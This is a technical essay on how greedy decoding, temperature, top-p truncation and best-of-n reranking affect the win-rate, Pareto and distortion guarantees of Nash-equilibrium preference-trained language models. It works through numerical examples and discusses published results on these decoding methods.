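Greedy decoding also keeps Pareto efficiency, which means never returning a response y if everyone prefers some other response y′. Suppose everyone has a consistent ranking. Anyone who prefers y to a third response z then also prefers y′ to z, so y′ does at least as well as y against every z. It does strictly better than y against both y and y′. If π* sometimes returned y, then y would win half of its comparisons against π* and y′ would win more than half, which is impossible against an equilibrium. The argument fails without consistent rankings. If everyone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the equilibrium can return any of the three, even though everyone prefers another response to it.

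None of these arguments requires the response to be the most likely one, but they do require an exact equilibrium. Suppose instead that the trained policy has an exploitability gap of g, so that no response wins more than 1/2 + g against it. The same averaging argument then shows that a response with probability w wins at least

1/2 − g · (1 − w)/w

against the policy. With g = 0.01 and w = 0.43, the shortfall is at most 0.013. With w = 0.001, the bound says nothing, and any particular paragraph of text has a far smaller probability than that. For long responses, the bound is useful only if w is the total probability of a group of interchangeable wordings.

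### The effect on average utility

Win rates measure how many people prefer a response but not how strongly they prefer it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study the average utility people get from a policy trained only on comparisons. In their model, each person's utility u(y) for a response lies between 0 and 1, and the person prefers y to y′ with probability σ(β · (u(y) − u(y′))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). At low β, choices are close to random, while at high β people nearly always choose the response they like more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility of its policy, so 1 is perfect.

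Gölz and colleagues prove that the maximal lottery, the equilibrium without a penalty, has a distortion of

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This distortion bound is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. They also prove that no rule can guarantee a lower distortion when there are many responses and each person gives only one comparison.

The proof of the upper bound relies on the mixture. Write U for average utility and ℓ for (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. For any two responses,

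P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 ≤ β · [ U(y)/4 − ℓ · U(y′) ]

Both sides are averages over responses, so the inequality also holds for policies. The equilibrium π* wins at least half of its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility, so U(π*)/4 is at least ℓ times that policy's utility. That policy's utility is therefore at most D = 1/(4ℓ) times U(π*).

A greedy answer may lose to the utility-maximizing response, so this step fails. But the greedy answer y ties with π*, and applying the inequality to that tie gives U(y) ≥ U(π*)/D. Combining the two steps shows that the greedy answer's distortion is at most D². The lower bound for all rules also applies to greedy decoding, so its worst-case distortion at β = 5 is between 2.5 and 6.4, though these calculations do not determine the exact value.

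The Borda rule also returns a single response, the one with the highest average win rate against randomly drawn rivals. RLHF approaches this rule as the penalty vanishes. Gölz and colleagues prove the same upper bound, D², for Borda. They also show that its distortion is strictly worse than D and, when β is large, at least about β, which is roughly twice the distortion of the maximal lottery. These results make it plausible that a greedy answer loses some utility in the worst case, but they don't prove it, because Borda's choice can differ from the equilibrium's most likely response.

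The results for deterministic rules are much worse when people always choose the response they like more. Gölz and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the distortion of any deterministic rule then grows at least in proportion to m², where m is the number of responses, and that deterministic rules that always pick a Condorcet winner have infinite distortion. Sampling from the equilibrium doesn't necessarily help. Suppose 51% of people get utility 0.01 from A and nothing from B, while 49% get 1 from B and nothing from A. A is the Condorcet winner, so sampling from the equilibrium and greedy decoding both always return A, although B's average utility is about 96 times as high. With noisy choices at β = 5, the nearly indifferent group splits almost evenly, so B wins 74% of comparisons.

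Actual losses may be much smaller than these bounds. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the factor D to policies that give different mixtures to different groups of users, which may overlap. They tested their method, GLHF, on human ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.28 for NLHF and 1.08 for GLHF. These figures use the average utility of each policy's mixture, so they don't measure the effect of greedy decoding.

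### When training penalizes distance from the reference

Practical NLHF aims for the regularized equilibrium π_τ, whose most likely response can lack all of these properties. A response that was likely enough under the reference policy can remain the most likely one even if people prefer others to it. In the two-response example where the reference model made the less popular response ten times as likely, greedy decoding returned that response instead of the Condorcet winner. The response was also outside the Smith set, which contains only the Condorcet winner when one exists.

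Pareto efficiency can fail too. Suppose a model can answer a prompt with a brief refusal or with any of a huge number of hundred-token explanations. Everyone finds the explanations equally good and prefers each of them to the refusal. The reference policy gives the refusal probability 0.1 and each explanation probability 2^(−100), as if each of its tokens had probability 1/2.

Against π_τ, each explanation's win rate is 0.5 higher than the refusal's. At τ = 0.008, the setting Munos and colleagues used, this multiplies each explanation's odds against the refusal by e^62.5, or about 10^27. The refusal started out about 10^29 times as likely as any single explanation, so it is still the most likely response, by a factor of about 90. Sampling from π_τ would produce a refusal only about once in 10^28 draws, but a decoder that found the exact most likely response would return the refusal, which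 nobody wants. If the refusal has zero utility for everyone, its distortion is infinite.

The mixture does better. Gölz and colleagues prove that the regularized equilibrium achieves at least 1/D of the highest average utility of any policy whose KL divergence from the reference is no larger.

Regularization does not always cause such failures. In the running example with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, y3 is still the most likely response, and greedy decoding lowers the worst-case win rate from 0.488 to 0.358. Above τ ≈ 0.16, y2 becomes the most likely. The penalty then keeps the policy close to the uniform reference, so responses with higher average win rates are more likely, and y2 has the highest average, which makes it the Borda winner. y2's worst-case win rate is also 0.358.

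### Splitting an answer into paraphrases

The refusal came first because it had a single wording, while the explanations divided their probability among many. This can also happen without a penalty. If we split y3 into two paraphrases, y3a and y3b, that everyone considers equally good, their combined equilibrium probability is still 0.433 because, as Halpern and colleagues note, exact duplicates do not affect a maximal lottery. Voting theorists call this property clone independence.

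The most likely response does not have this property. If the two paraphrases split y3's probability equally, each has 0.217, and y1 and y2 tie as the most likely responses at 0.283. Greedy decoding then returns y1 or y2, depending on how it breaks the tie. If it returns y1, the worst-case win rate falls from 0.358 to 0.283, although nobody's preferences have changed. An uneven split has the same effect as long as the less likely paraphrase has at least 35% of y3's probability.

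If y3a and y3b are exact duplicates, the split of probability between them is undetermined, but even a slight preference for one determines it. If 51% of people prefer y3a to y3b, and the two do equally well against y1 and y2, then y3a does better than y3b against any mixture containing either of them. The unpenalized equilibrium therefore gives y3a the whole 0.433 and y3b nothing, so greedy decoding returns y3a. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates can change a maximal lottery however similar they are, and this is an example.

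A regularized equilibrium changes more gradually, because a slight preference only slightly shifts the relative probabilities that the wordings had under the reference policy. How many ways the reference model tends to phrase each answer can therefore determine which answer greedy decoding returns.

### Choosing one token at a time

The examples so far assume a decoder that finds the most likely complete response. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, so it can miss that response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and that A has ten equally likely continuations while B has one. Greedy decoding chooses A and returns a response with probability 0.06, although the response that begins with B has probability 0.4. Lowering the temperature at each token also moves probability toward A.

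This matters if the ten continuations are different answers, because greedy decoding has then returned a 6% answer instead of a 40% one. If they are paraphrases, it has found the answer with the most total probability, which a search for the single most likely response would have missed. In the refusal example, choosing tokens one at a time avoids the refusal because the first token of a refusal has almost no probability under π_τ.

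The result also depends on where the wordings diverge, which may have nothing to do with what people prefer. If y3a and y3b start with the same token, and y1 and y2 each start with a different one, greedy decoding follows the 0.433 branch and returns a version of y3. But if y1 and y2 both begin with "The" and y3 does not, that branch has a probability of 0.567, and greedy decoding returns y1 or y2 even if y3 has only one wording.

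In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, a paper on the theory of models that train on their own judgments, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that greedy decoding can miss a model's unique most likely response when that response has a probability of at most 1/2. The response that begins with B is an example. The result does not imply that greedy decoding always misses such a response.

If a complete response has a probability of more than 1/2, greedy decoding always finds it, because at every step the response's next token must also have a probability of more than 1/2. Long responses rarely meet this condition. As Fu and colleagues point out, if no token has a probability above α, a response of H tokens has a probability of at most α^H. With α = 0.9, this bound falls below 1/2 at the seventh token.

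Greedy decoding can miss the most likely response, but it keeps the properties that hold for every response an exact equilibrium can return. It chooses a token with positive probability at each step, so the complete response also has positive probability. The response is therefore in the Smith set, is Pareto efficient when rankings are consistent, and has a distortion of at most D². These guarantees are much weaker for a trained network, because a softmax gives some probability to every response and training only approximates the equilibrium.

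Learning theorists use the phrase "greedy sampling" for a rule for learning from preference data, in which the learner acts directly on its current estimates without adjusting them up or down for uncertainty. The learned policy is still the KL-regularized one, which spreads probability over many responses. Performance guarantees for greedy sampling therefore do not support decoding a trained model greedily.

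### Greedy play in matching pennies

A direct test of greedy decoding on Nash-trained models would compare a model's greedy answers with their strongest rivals, but the closest available evidence comes from a different setting. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four language models play simple games for 50 rounds against copies of themselves. One game was matching pennies, in which each player chooses heads or tails, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability. The prompt stated this equilibrium and listed all previous moves.

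With greedy decoding, the three larger models, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, each alternated between heads and tails in step with a copy of itself. Player A won all 50 rounds with two of the models and finished with 42 points with the third, while player B lost the same amount. Yet each player chose heads half the time, so the study's measure of distance from equilibrium was exactly zero. With the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, one player ended up always choosing tails.

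Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that greedy decoding could not have reached the equilibrium, because a deterministic player cannot randomize. This follows from the definition of greedy decoding, without any experiment. The experiment illustrates the behavior that can replace randomization, including a pattern that has the right frequencies but that an attentive opponent could predict perfectly.

The models also fell short of equilibrium play without greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.7, the larger models still matched the equilibrium frequencies mainly by alternating. In another test, with 12 randomly generated games whose only equilibrium was mixed, no model came close to that equilibrium at either temperature. These were general-purpose models following a prompt and had not been trained toward an equilibrium of these games, so the experiment can't show how much a model that had learned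 the right mixture would lose under greedy decoding.

The alternation in matching pennies suggests how tests of a Nash-trained model could mislead. The prompt changed every round because it included the history, so a deterministic model could still vary its moves. A chatbot decoded greedily could likewise give different answers to slightly different wordings of a question. Pooled over many wordings, its answers might match the frequencies of the equilibrium mixture, even though it always gave the same answer to any one wording. A test of the guarantee therefore has to repeat the identical prompt.

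## What do lower temperature and top-p truncation do?

Greedy decoding is the extreme case of both lowering the temperature and top-p truncation. At less extreme settings, the model still samples randomly, but with different probabilities from the ones it learned.

This section reuses the example with three responses and three types of people, and assumes that the decoder applies temperature to whole responses, raising each response's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Deployed decoders apply temperature to tokens instead, which is equivalent if each response is a single token. All the figures below are calculated from this example.

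| Temperature | y1 and y2, each | y3 | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.382 | 0.487 |
| 1 | 0.283 | 0.433 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.261 | 0.478 | 0.489 |
| 0.5 | 0.230 | 0.539 | 0.474 |
| 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.732 | 0.425 |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 0.358 |

Below T = 1, y3 is more likely than at equilibrium, so the best opponent always answers y1. The win rate against that opponent is 0.358 + a/2, where y1 and y2 each have probability a. At T = 0.5 the loss is 0.026, a quarter of the total variation distance between the T = 0.5 mixture and the equilibrium mixture. Above T = 1, y3 is less likely than at equilibrium, and the best opponent always answers y2. Even at an extremely high temperature, which makes the three responses equally likely, the loss is only 0.025 here.

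If one response is r times as likely as another, sampling at temperature T makes it r^(1/T) times as likely. Equally likely responses therefore stay equally likely, and a uniform equilibrium is unchanged at any positive temperature. Maura-Rivero and colleagues' color model had a uniform equilibrium as its target, with each color at probability one third.

A trained model will only be close to uniform, however, and low temperatures magnify small errors, so the damage depends on how uneven the mixture is to begin with. If that model had learned 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, a temperature of 0.1 would change these to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, with a worst-case win rate of 0.483. At T = 0.01, the first color would have a probability of 0.91.

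For temperatures near 1, a first-order expansion makes this exact:

d(π, q) ≈ ½ · |1/T − 1| · (average distance of log π(y) from its mean)

In the running example at T = 0.7, the formula gives 0.045, which agrees with the direct calculation. For long responses, log π(y) can vary widely. Suppose a response has 100 independent tokens, and each token's log-probability has a standard deviation of 1 (natural log). A normal approximation then gives a distance of about 0.21 at T = 0.95 and 0.97 at T = 0.7. A modest change in temperature can thus move nearly all the probability to different exact texts, although much of it may move between different wordings of the same content.

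### Why a lower temperature is not a weaker penalty

Lowering T and training with a smaller penalty τ both concentrate the policy, so it is natural to treat one as a cheap substitute for the other. The formula for the regularized equilibrium shows where they differ. Raising it to the power 1/T gives the tempered policy:

q(y) ∝ μ(y)^(1/T) · exp( P(y ≻ π_τ) / (τT) )

Training with a penalty of τT instead would give

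π_{τT}(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π_{τT}) / (τT) )

The denominators match, but tempering also sharpens the reference policy μ, and it keeps the win rates measured against the old equilibrium π_τ.

The two-response example isolates the effect of the reference. In it, 60% of people prefer y1 to y2, and y1's win rate is 0.1 higher than y2's against any policy, so it does not matter which equilibrium the win rates refer to. With τ = 0.1 and a reference that makes y2 ten times as likely as y1, the trained policy returns y2 79% of the time and has a worst-case win rate of 0.421. Training with τ = 0.05 instead would give preferences more weight, lowering y2's share to 58% and raising the worst-case win rate to 0.443. Tempering the original policy at T = 0.5 squares the reference's bias toward y2 as well as the effect of preferences, which raises y2's share to 93% and lowers the worst-case win rate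 to 0.407.

With a uniform reference, sharpening μ has no effect, so only the outdated win rates matter. In the running example at τ = 0.1, the regularized equilibrium has a worst-case win rate of 0.488. Retraining at τ = 0.05 gives a mixture of about (0.261, 0.329, 0.410) and raises this to 0.490. Tempering at T = 0.5 gives (0.212, 0.365, 0.423) and lowers it to 0.478. Tempering puts more probability on y2 and y3, which did well against the old mixture, but does not adjust for the resulting change in the mixture. In a cycle, that adjustment stops any one response from becoming too common.

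The two operations are equivalent when the reference is uniform and the gaps in win rate don't depend on the opponent. If the reference in the two-response example is uniform, either operation raises the probability of y1 from 73% to 88% and the worst-case win rate from 0.473 to 0.488. Under ordinary RLHF, a response's reward doesn't depend on the policy, so the sharpened reference is the only difference between the two operations.

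Chang, Cohen and Sung (2023), in *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations*, derive temperature sampling as the solution to an optimization problem at each token. Their objective can be rearranged as

maximize: average of log p(token) + T · entropy

where p is the model's own next-token distribution. Nothing in this objective refers to preferences, except through p. The same objective applied to whole responses uses log π_τ(y), which equals log μ(y) + P(y ≻ π_τ)/τ plus a constant. At Munos and colleagues' τ of 0.008, being ten times as likely under the reference is worth as much as 1.8 percentage points of win rate. Changing T leaves that exchange rate alone. Halving τ would halve it, to 0.9 points.

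### Tempering tokens and tempering responses

In the two-branch example from the discussion of greedy decoding, the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and A has ten equally likely continuations while B has one. Tempering whole responses at T = 0.5 squares the probability of each. The B response gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the ten A responses get a total of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, so B's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.82. Tempering each token at the same temperature squares 0.6 and 0.4 at the first step, which gives weights of 0.36 and 0.16, so B's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.31.

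In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) prove that tempering whole responses and tempering individual tokens generally sample from different distributions, and they call the belief that the two are equivalent a common misconception. Tempering responses raises the probability of each complete response to a power, then sums over the responses that share a next token. Tempering tokens sums first and then applies the power. As a result, tempering responses favors tokens with a few likely continuations, while tempering tokens favors tokens with many unlikely ones.

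*Sample Where You Struggle* (Ji et al., 2026) expresses the next-token distribution under response-level tempering as the ordinary low-temperature distribution multiplied by a factor for the quality of what can follow each token. To get this factor, the probability of each possible continuation is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are added. At T = 0.5, A's ten continuations, each with probability 0.1, give it a factor of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, while B's single certain continuation gives it a factor of 1. Multiplying by these factors changes the token-level weights of A and B from 0.36 and 0.16 to 0.036 and 0.16.

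A uniform equilibrium is guaranteed to stay unchanged at any positive temperature only if the decoder applies the temperature to whole responses rather than to each token. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) describes a model that suggests "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" with probability 0.3 each and gives an irrelevant answer otherwise. The first two share a first token, so lowering the token temperature shifts probability toward both of them and away from the third. If we leave out the irrelevant answers and set T = 0.5, the probabilities go from one third each to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If these were the three moves of rock-paper-scissors, the worst-case win rate would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the preferences are symmetric across the moves.

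In the running example, shared first tokens happen to reduce the loss in worst-case win rate. If y1 and y2 both begin with "The" and y3 does not, tempering tokens at T = 0.5 lowers y3's probability to 0.369, whereas tempering whole responses raises it to 0.539. The worst-case win rate is 0.484 with token tempering and 0.474 with response tempering.

Response-level tempering has its own bias, against answers with many wordings. If an answer has total probability w, split equally among K wordings, its weight after tempering is

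K · (w/K)^(1/T) = w^(1/T) · K^(1 − 1/T)

At T = 0.5 this is w²/K. Suppose y3 has a hundred equally likely paraphrases, while y1 and y2 have one wording each. Response-level tempering at T = 0.5 then cuts y3's total probability from 0.433 to 0.012, and the worst-case win rate falls to 0.395. Token-level tempering does better if the first token determines the answer, because later tokens then affect only the wording. In that case the worst-case win rate is 0.474, as in the table. Neither procedure preserves the equilibrium in general. Their effects depend on where the answers diverge and how many ways each can be phrased.

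Response-level tempering also takes a lot of computation, because the decoder has to account for every possible continuation. Shih and colleagues avoid this computation at run time by fine-tuning the model to match its own tempered distribution. They weight each training text by a power of its probability. To keep training stable, they clip the weights and limit how far ahead they look, so the match is approximate. On a multiple-choice analogy task, this method improved GPT-2's accuracy by 10% over token-level tempering.

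Karan and Du leave the model unchanged and use a Markov chain. Their sampler extends a response in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it repeatedly picks a random position, regenerates everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version by comparing its probability with the old one's. With ten steps per block, the sampler generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution by reweighting and resampling a group of responses in parallel, and reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed of the Markov chain. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) uses no chain and approximates the distribution token by token.

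Karan and Du measured length-adjusted win rates for three small models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4-Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's own.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature, by token | Response-level tempering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.61% | 2.09% | 2.88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.05% | 5.29% | 8.59% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 14.82% | 18.15% | 17.65% |

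Token-level tempering lowered the win rate of one model and raised it for the other two. If each comparison counted as a plain win or loss, a win rate near 7% on 805 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the drop from 7.05% to 5.29% could be due to chance. The 3.3-point gap between the two kinds of tempering on the same model is harder to explain by chance. None of these models was trained toward a Nash equilibrium, and a win rate against one fixed, much stronger opponent is weak evidence of worst-case performance. Still, the results suggest that the choice between tempering tokens and tempering responses can matter as much as the choice to temper at all.

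Most other evaluations of response-level tempering concern mathematics and programming. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) notes that they mainly report single-answer accuracy and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Pass@k measures whether the model can still reach a correct answer, but not how it divides probability among different answers, which is what an equilibrium mixture specifies.

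### What top-p removes

Temperature changes a mixture gradually, while top-p truncation can leave it intact at one setting and remove a whole response at a slightly lower one. If each response in the running example is a single token, the two most likely have a combined probability of 0.717. At p = 0.9, it takes all three responses to reach the threshold, so the mixture and its worst-case win rate of 0.500 do not change. At p = 0.7, two are enough, so the decoder keeps y3 and either y1 or y2, depending on how it breaks the tie between them.

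If truncation drops y1, the model returns y2 with probability 0.395 and y3 with probability 0.605. Most people prefer y3 to y2, so the best opponent always answers y3 and holds the model to a win rate of 0.444. If truncation drops y2, y1 and y3 remain, and an opponent that always answers y1 holds the model to 0.414. Which response is dropped can depend on an implementation detail unrelated to preferences, such as the order of tokens in the vocabulary. Once p is 0.433 or lower, only y3 remains, and the result is greedy decoding.

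The loss has a simple general form when truncation removes responses with total probability w and scales up the others in proportion. The equilibrium wins at least half of its comparisons against any opponent π′, and this win rate is an average over removed and surviving responses. Solving for the survivors gives

loss against π′ ≤ w/(1 − w) · [ P(removed responses ≻ π′) − 1/2 ]

Truncation therefore causes a large loss when the removed responses were the ones that beat π′. Dropping y2 causes a larger loss than dropping y1 because y2 beats y1 by the largest majority in the cycle. Since no win rate exceeds 1, the loss is at most w/(2(1 − w)). For w = 0.1, this bound is 0.056. The general bound, which does not assume that the original policy is an equilibrium, is 0.1.

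Tempering whole responses never harms a uniform mixture, but top-p truncation can. In the circle of ten responses, where nine out of ten people prefer each response to the next, truncating the uniform mixture at p = 0.85 keeps nine responses and removes one arbitrarily. By the formula, the worst-case win rate falls to 0.456, against an opponent that always gives the response that the removed one beats nine to one.

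Shared tokens also affect truncation. If y1 and y2 both begin with "The", the two possible first tokens have probabilities of 0.567 and 0.433. At p = 0.7 the decoder keeps both tokens and both continuations of "The", so the mixture is unchanged, whereas this setting would remove a response if there were no shared token. At p = 0.55 the decoder discards y3 at the first step. The model then returns y1 and y2 half the time each, and its worst-case win rate is 0.392, lower than at p = 0.7 without the shared token, whichever way the tie is broken.

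When a system uses both settings, the order matters. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual order as temperature first, then top-p. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the leading tokens, so fewer tokens are needed to reach the top-p threshold. In the running example, p = 0.75 keeps all three responses at T = 1, and T = 0.5 without top-p gives a worst-case win rate of 0.474. Applying T = 0.5 first raises the probability of the leading pair to 0.770, which exceeds 0.75, so top-p then removes the third response. The worst-case win rate falls to 0.458 or 0.401, depending on the tie-break. Applying top-p first keeps all three responses and the worst-case win rate of 0.474. *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (2026) notes that in this order the set of candidate tokens does not depend on the temperature.

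### How truncation adds up over a long response

Top-p truncation discards at most 1 − p of the probability at each step, so the earlier argument about small changes at every token applies to it. An L-token response drawn from the untruncated policy therefore has a probability of at least p^L of using only tokens that top-p would keep.

Truncation only raises the probability of the responses that survive, because each step divides by the kept probability, which is at most 1. All the probability that moves comes from responses that truncation makes impossible. The total variation distance is exactly their share of the original policy, and so

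d(π, q) ≤ 1 − p^L

For p = 0.95 and L = 100, the bound is 1 − 0.006 = 0.994. It first exceeds 1/2 at the fourteenth token, and from then on it no longer implies a positive worst-case win rate.

Actual distances are usually smaller, mainly because the kept set often contains much more probability than p requires. At many positions, such as the end of a common word, a language model gives one token nearly all the probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* notes that the set can shrink to one or two tokens when the model is confident. If the one remaining token has a probability of 0.999, the decoder discards only 0.001. Suppose that 80 of 100 tokens are like this and that the decoder keeps a probability of 0.96 at each of the other 20. The decoder keeps all 100 tokens with probability 0.999^80 × 0.96^20 = 0.41, so the distance is 0.59, which is still large but well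 below 0.994.

Truncation can greatly change the distribution over exact texts without lowering the win rate. Suppose the first token determines whether the model gives y1, y2 or y3, and people do not care about the wording after that. Let y3 be a 50-token paragraph in which truncation removes exactly 5% of the probability at every token after the first, while y1 and y2 are short and lose nothing. The wordings of y3 that survive truncation had only about 8% of its original probability. The total variation distance between the original and truncated distributions is 0.40, but the model still gives some version of y3 with probability 0.433, and its worst-case win rate remains 0.500.

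This works because the decoder rescales the probabilities at every token. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compares that method with rescaling once over all complete responses, which preserves the relative probabilities of the texts that remain. Here, the second method would cut y3 to 8% of its former weight before rescaling, giving the three answers probabilities of 0.472, 0.472 and 0.056 and a worst-case win rate of 0.406. Token-level rescaling does better here because it shifts probability from the removed wordings of an answer to other wordings of the same answer. It could do worse if the wordings removed from one branch had belonged to different answers.

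Gareev and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the two versions is at most L · log(1/p), which is 5.1 for 100 tokens at p = 0.95, and that for some models it grows in proportion to length. They also compared samples from Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters using MAUVE, a score for how closely a set of texts resembles human writing. At p = 0.9, the largest model scored 0.507 with token-level rescaling and 0.110 with global rescaling. Global rescaling also tended to produce shorter, more repetitive texts. Preserving the model's relative probabilities did not improve the text, although MAUVE measured resemblance to web text rather than preference, and these models had no preference training.

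Truncation can also raise win rates. A trained network gives a little probability to bad tokens at every step, and sampling one can spoil a response. If a policy has a worst-case win rate of 0.470, and 4% of its responses are garbled and lose every comparison, removing those responses raises the worst-case win rate to 0.470/0.96 = 0.490. An exact unpenalized equilibrium contains no such responses, because every response it can return has a win rate of one half against the mixture. For a trained model, the net effect depends on whether the gain from removing garbled text exceeds the loss from removing answers that the mixture needs.

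A developer could measure the distance itself by drawing responses at T = 1 without truncation and counting how many contain a token that top-p would have cut. Published measurements mostly concern related quantities. Gareev and colleagues plot the product of kept probabilities over each sequence for the largest Pythia model, but only for top-k truncation, which keeps a fixed number of tokens. They find that the product varies less between sequences when k is large. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (2026) describes work by Kempton and Burrell, who found that this variation affects the balance between quality and diversity more than the average does. That is consistent with the math, because if every sequence had the same product, token-level and global rescaling would give the same distribution.

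*The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) defines an exclusion rate, the share of tokens in human-written text that a truncation rule would have prevented the model from generating. This rate is measured on human text, not on samples from the trained policy. There seems to be no published estimate of how much probability top-p removes from a Nash-trained model, or of how much of that probability belongs to distinct answers rather than alternative wordings.

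## What does best-of-n reranking do?

In best-of-n reranking, the model generates n complete drafts and a scorer picks one. The scorer can be a reward model, a language-model judge, or a simple rule such as preferring shorter answers. This adds information from outside the model, whereas temperature and top-p use only the model's own probabilities.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the resulting distribution for the case where no two responses have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draft scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n independent drafts scores no higher than y only if all n of them do, so

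q(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

Suppose the scorer in the running example ranks y1 first, y2 second and y3 last. The system then returns y3 only if every draft is y3, which has probability 0.433^n. It returns y1 if at least one draft is y1. The table shows the calculated results for drafts sampled from the exact equilibrium. The fifth column shows how often the reranked response would beat an ordinary sample if the scorer's ranking decided every comparison.

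| n | y1 | y2 | y3 | Win rate against the original policy, by the scorer's ranking | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.433 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.486 | 0.326 | 0.188 | 0.646 | 0.421 |
| 4 | 0.736 | 0.229 | 0.035 | 0.771 | 0.345 |
| 16 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.857 | 0.284 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.858 | 0.283 |

Under people's actual preferences, the reranked system wins exactly half of its comparisons against ordinary samples at every n, because every response ties with the equilibrium mixture. As n grows, it loses more and more often to an opponent that always answers y2. Under the scorer's ranking, however, reranking looks like a large improvement over ordinary samples. Beirami and colleagues prove that the reranked system's win rate under that ranking is at most n/(n + 1), because the best of n + 1 drafts is equally likely to be any one of them,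 and n of them belong to the reranked system.

This ranking contradicts two of the three majorities, and in a cycle every ranking contradicts at least one. A scorer that ranked y2 first, y1 second and y3 last would agree with two majorities, and its worst-case win rate at n = 4 would be 0.428. As n grows, that rate would fall to 0.358, the same as for greedy decoding.

### How far reranking can move a policy

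Beirami and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence of the reranked distribution from the original is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Earlier papers had treated this bound as the exact value. At n = 4 it gives 0.64, while the actual divergence in the running example is 0.57. The bound grows without limit as n increases, but the actual divergence never exceeds log(1/0.283) = 1.26, the value it would reach if the system always returned y1.

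The formula is nearly exact when every individual response is very unlikely, as with most long texts, but it can be far too high when a few responses have most of the probability. Beirami and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Gemma 9B on prompts that included "What is the capital of France?" For such prompts, the formula was already a loose bound at about 20 drafts. Drafts answering a question like this are often identical, so the scorer has few distinct responses to choose from.

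For an exact equilibrium, a short argument gives a floor on the worst-case win rate that holds for any scorer. Fix an opponent's response y′. Each draft has some probability of beating it, and the average of this probability over the policy's drafts is at least 1/2. Whichever draft the scorer picks, its probability of winning is at least the lowest of the n, and the lowest of n numbers between 0 and 1 is at least their product. Since the drafts are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, and therefore

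worst-case win rate of q ≥ (1/2)^n

This floor is 0.25 for two drafts and 0.06 for four. Unlike the bounds for temperature and top-p, it doesn't depend on the length of the response. Some games come close to the floor, such as one where a rival always beats nearly half of the policy's responses and always loses to nearly all the others. If the scorer ranks the losing half highest, the system wins only when every draft comes from the other half. The running example stays well above the floor because its majorities are narrower.

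### Why a correct reward model has nothing to rank

The scorer in the table had a fixed ranking. A developer would normally fit a reward model to human comparisons, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that people prefer y to z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the score. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem about the resulting ranking, assuming unlimited comparisons and a freely chosen score for each response.

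Let D be the distribution that supplies responses for comparison. Setting the derivative of the training loss with respect to r(y) to zero gives

average over z from D of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z from D of P(y ≻ z)

The right side is y's average win rate against responses from D, also called its Borda score. The left side increases with r(y), so the reward model ranks responses by their average win rate against D, even when no set of scores could reproduce the individual preferences. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Zermelo, who derived it for the case where the Bradley-Terry assumption holds.

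If the comparisons use samples from an exact, unpenalized equilibrium π*, every response that π* can return wins half of its comparisons against π*. These responses therefore all have the same Borda score, and a correctly fitted reward model gives them all the same reward. If the system breaks ties at random, reranking samples from π* leaves the policy unchanged.

If the reward model does rank these responses, the ranking must come from something else, such as estimation error. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a difference in the fourth decimal place has the same effect as a large one. Drawing more responses does not average out the error, because a fixed network gives the same text the same score each time, and it makes best-of-n more likely to return the response that the network happens to overrate.

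Comparison data from a different policy can also produce a ranking. Suppose developers fitted the reward model to samples from an earlier checkpoint, which returned y1, y2 and y3 with probabilities 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50. The responses' average win rates against that checkpoint are 0.528, 0.494 and 0.486, which gives the ranking in the table. y1 scored well because it beats y3, which the checkpoint returned too often. Favoring y1 would have been a sensible correction to the checkpoint, but the equilibrium already gives y1 the right probability, so reranking raises it too far.

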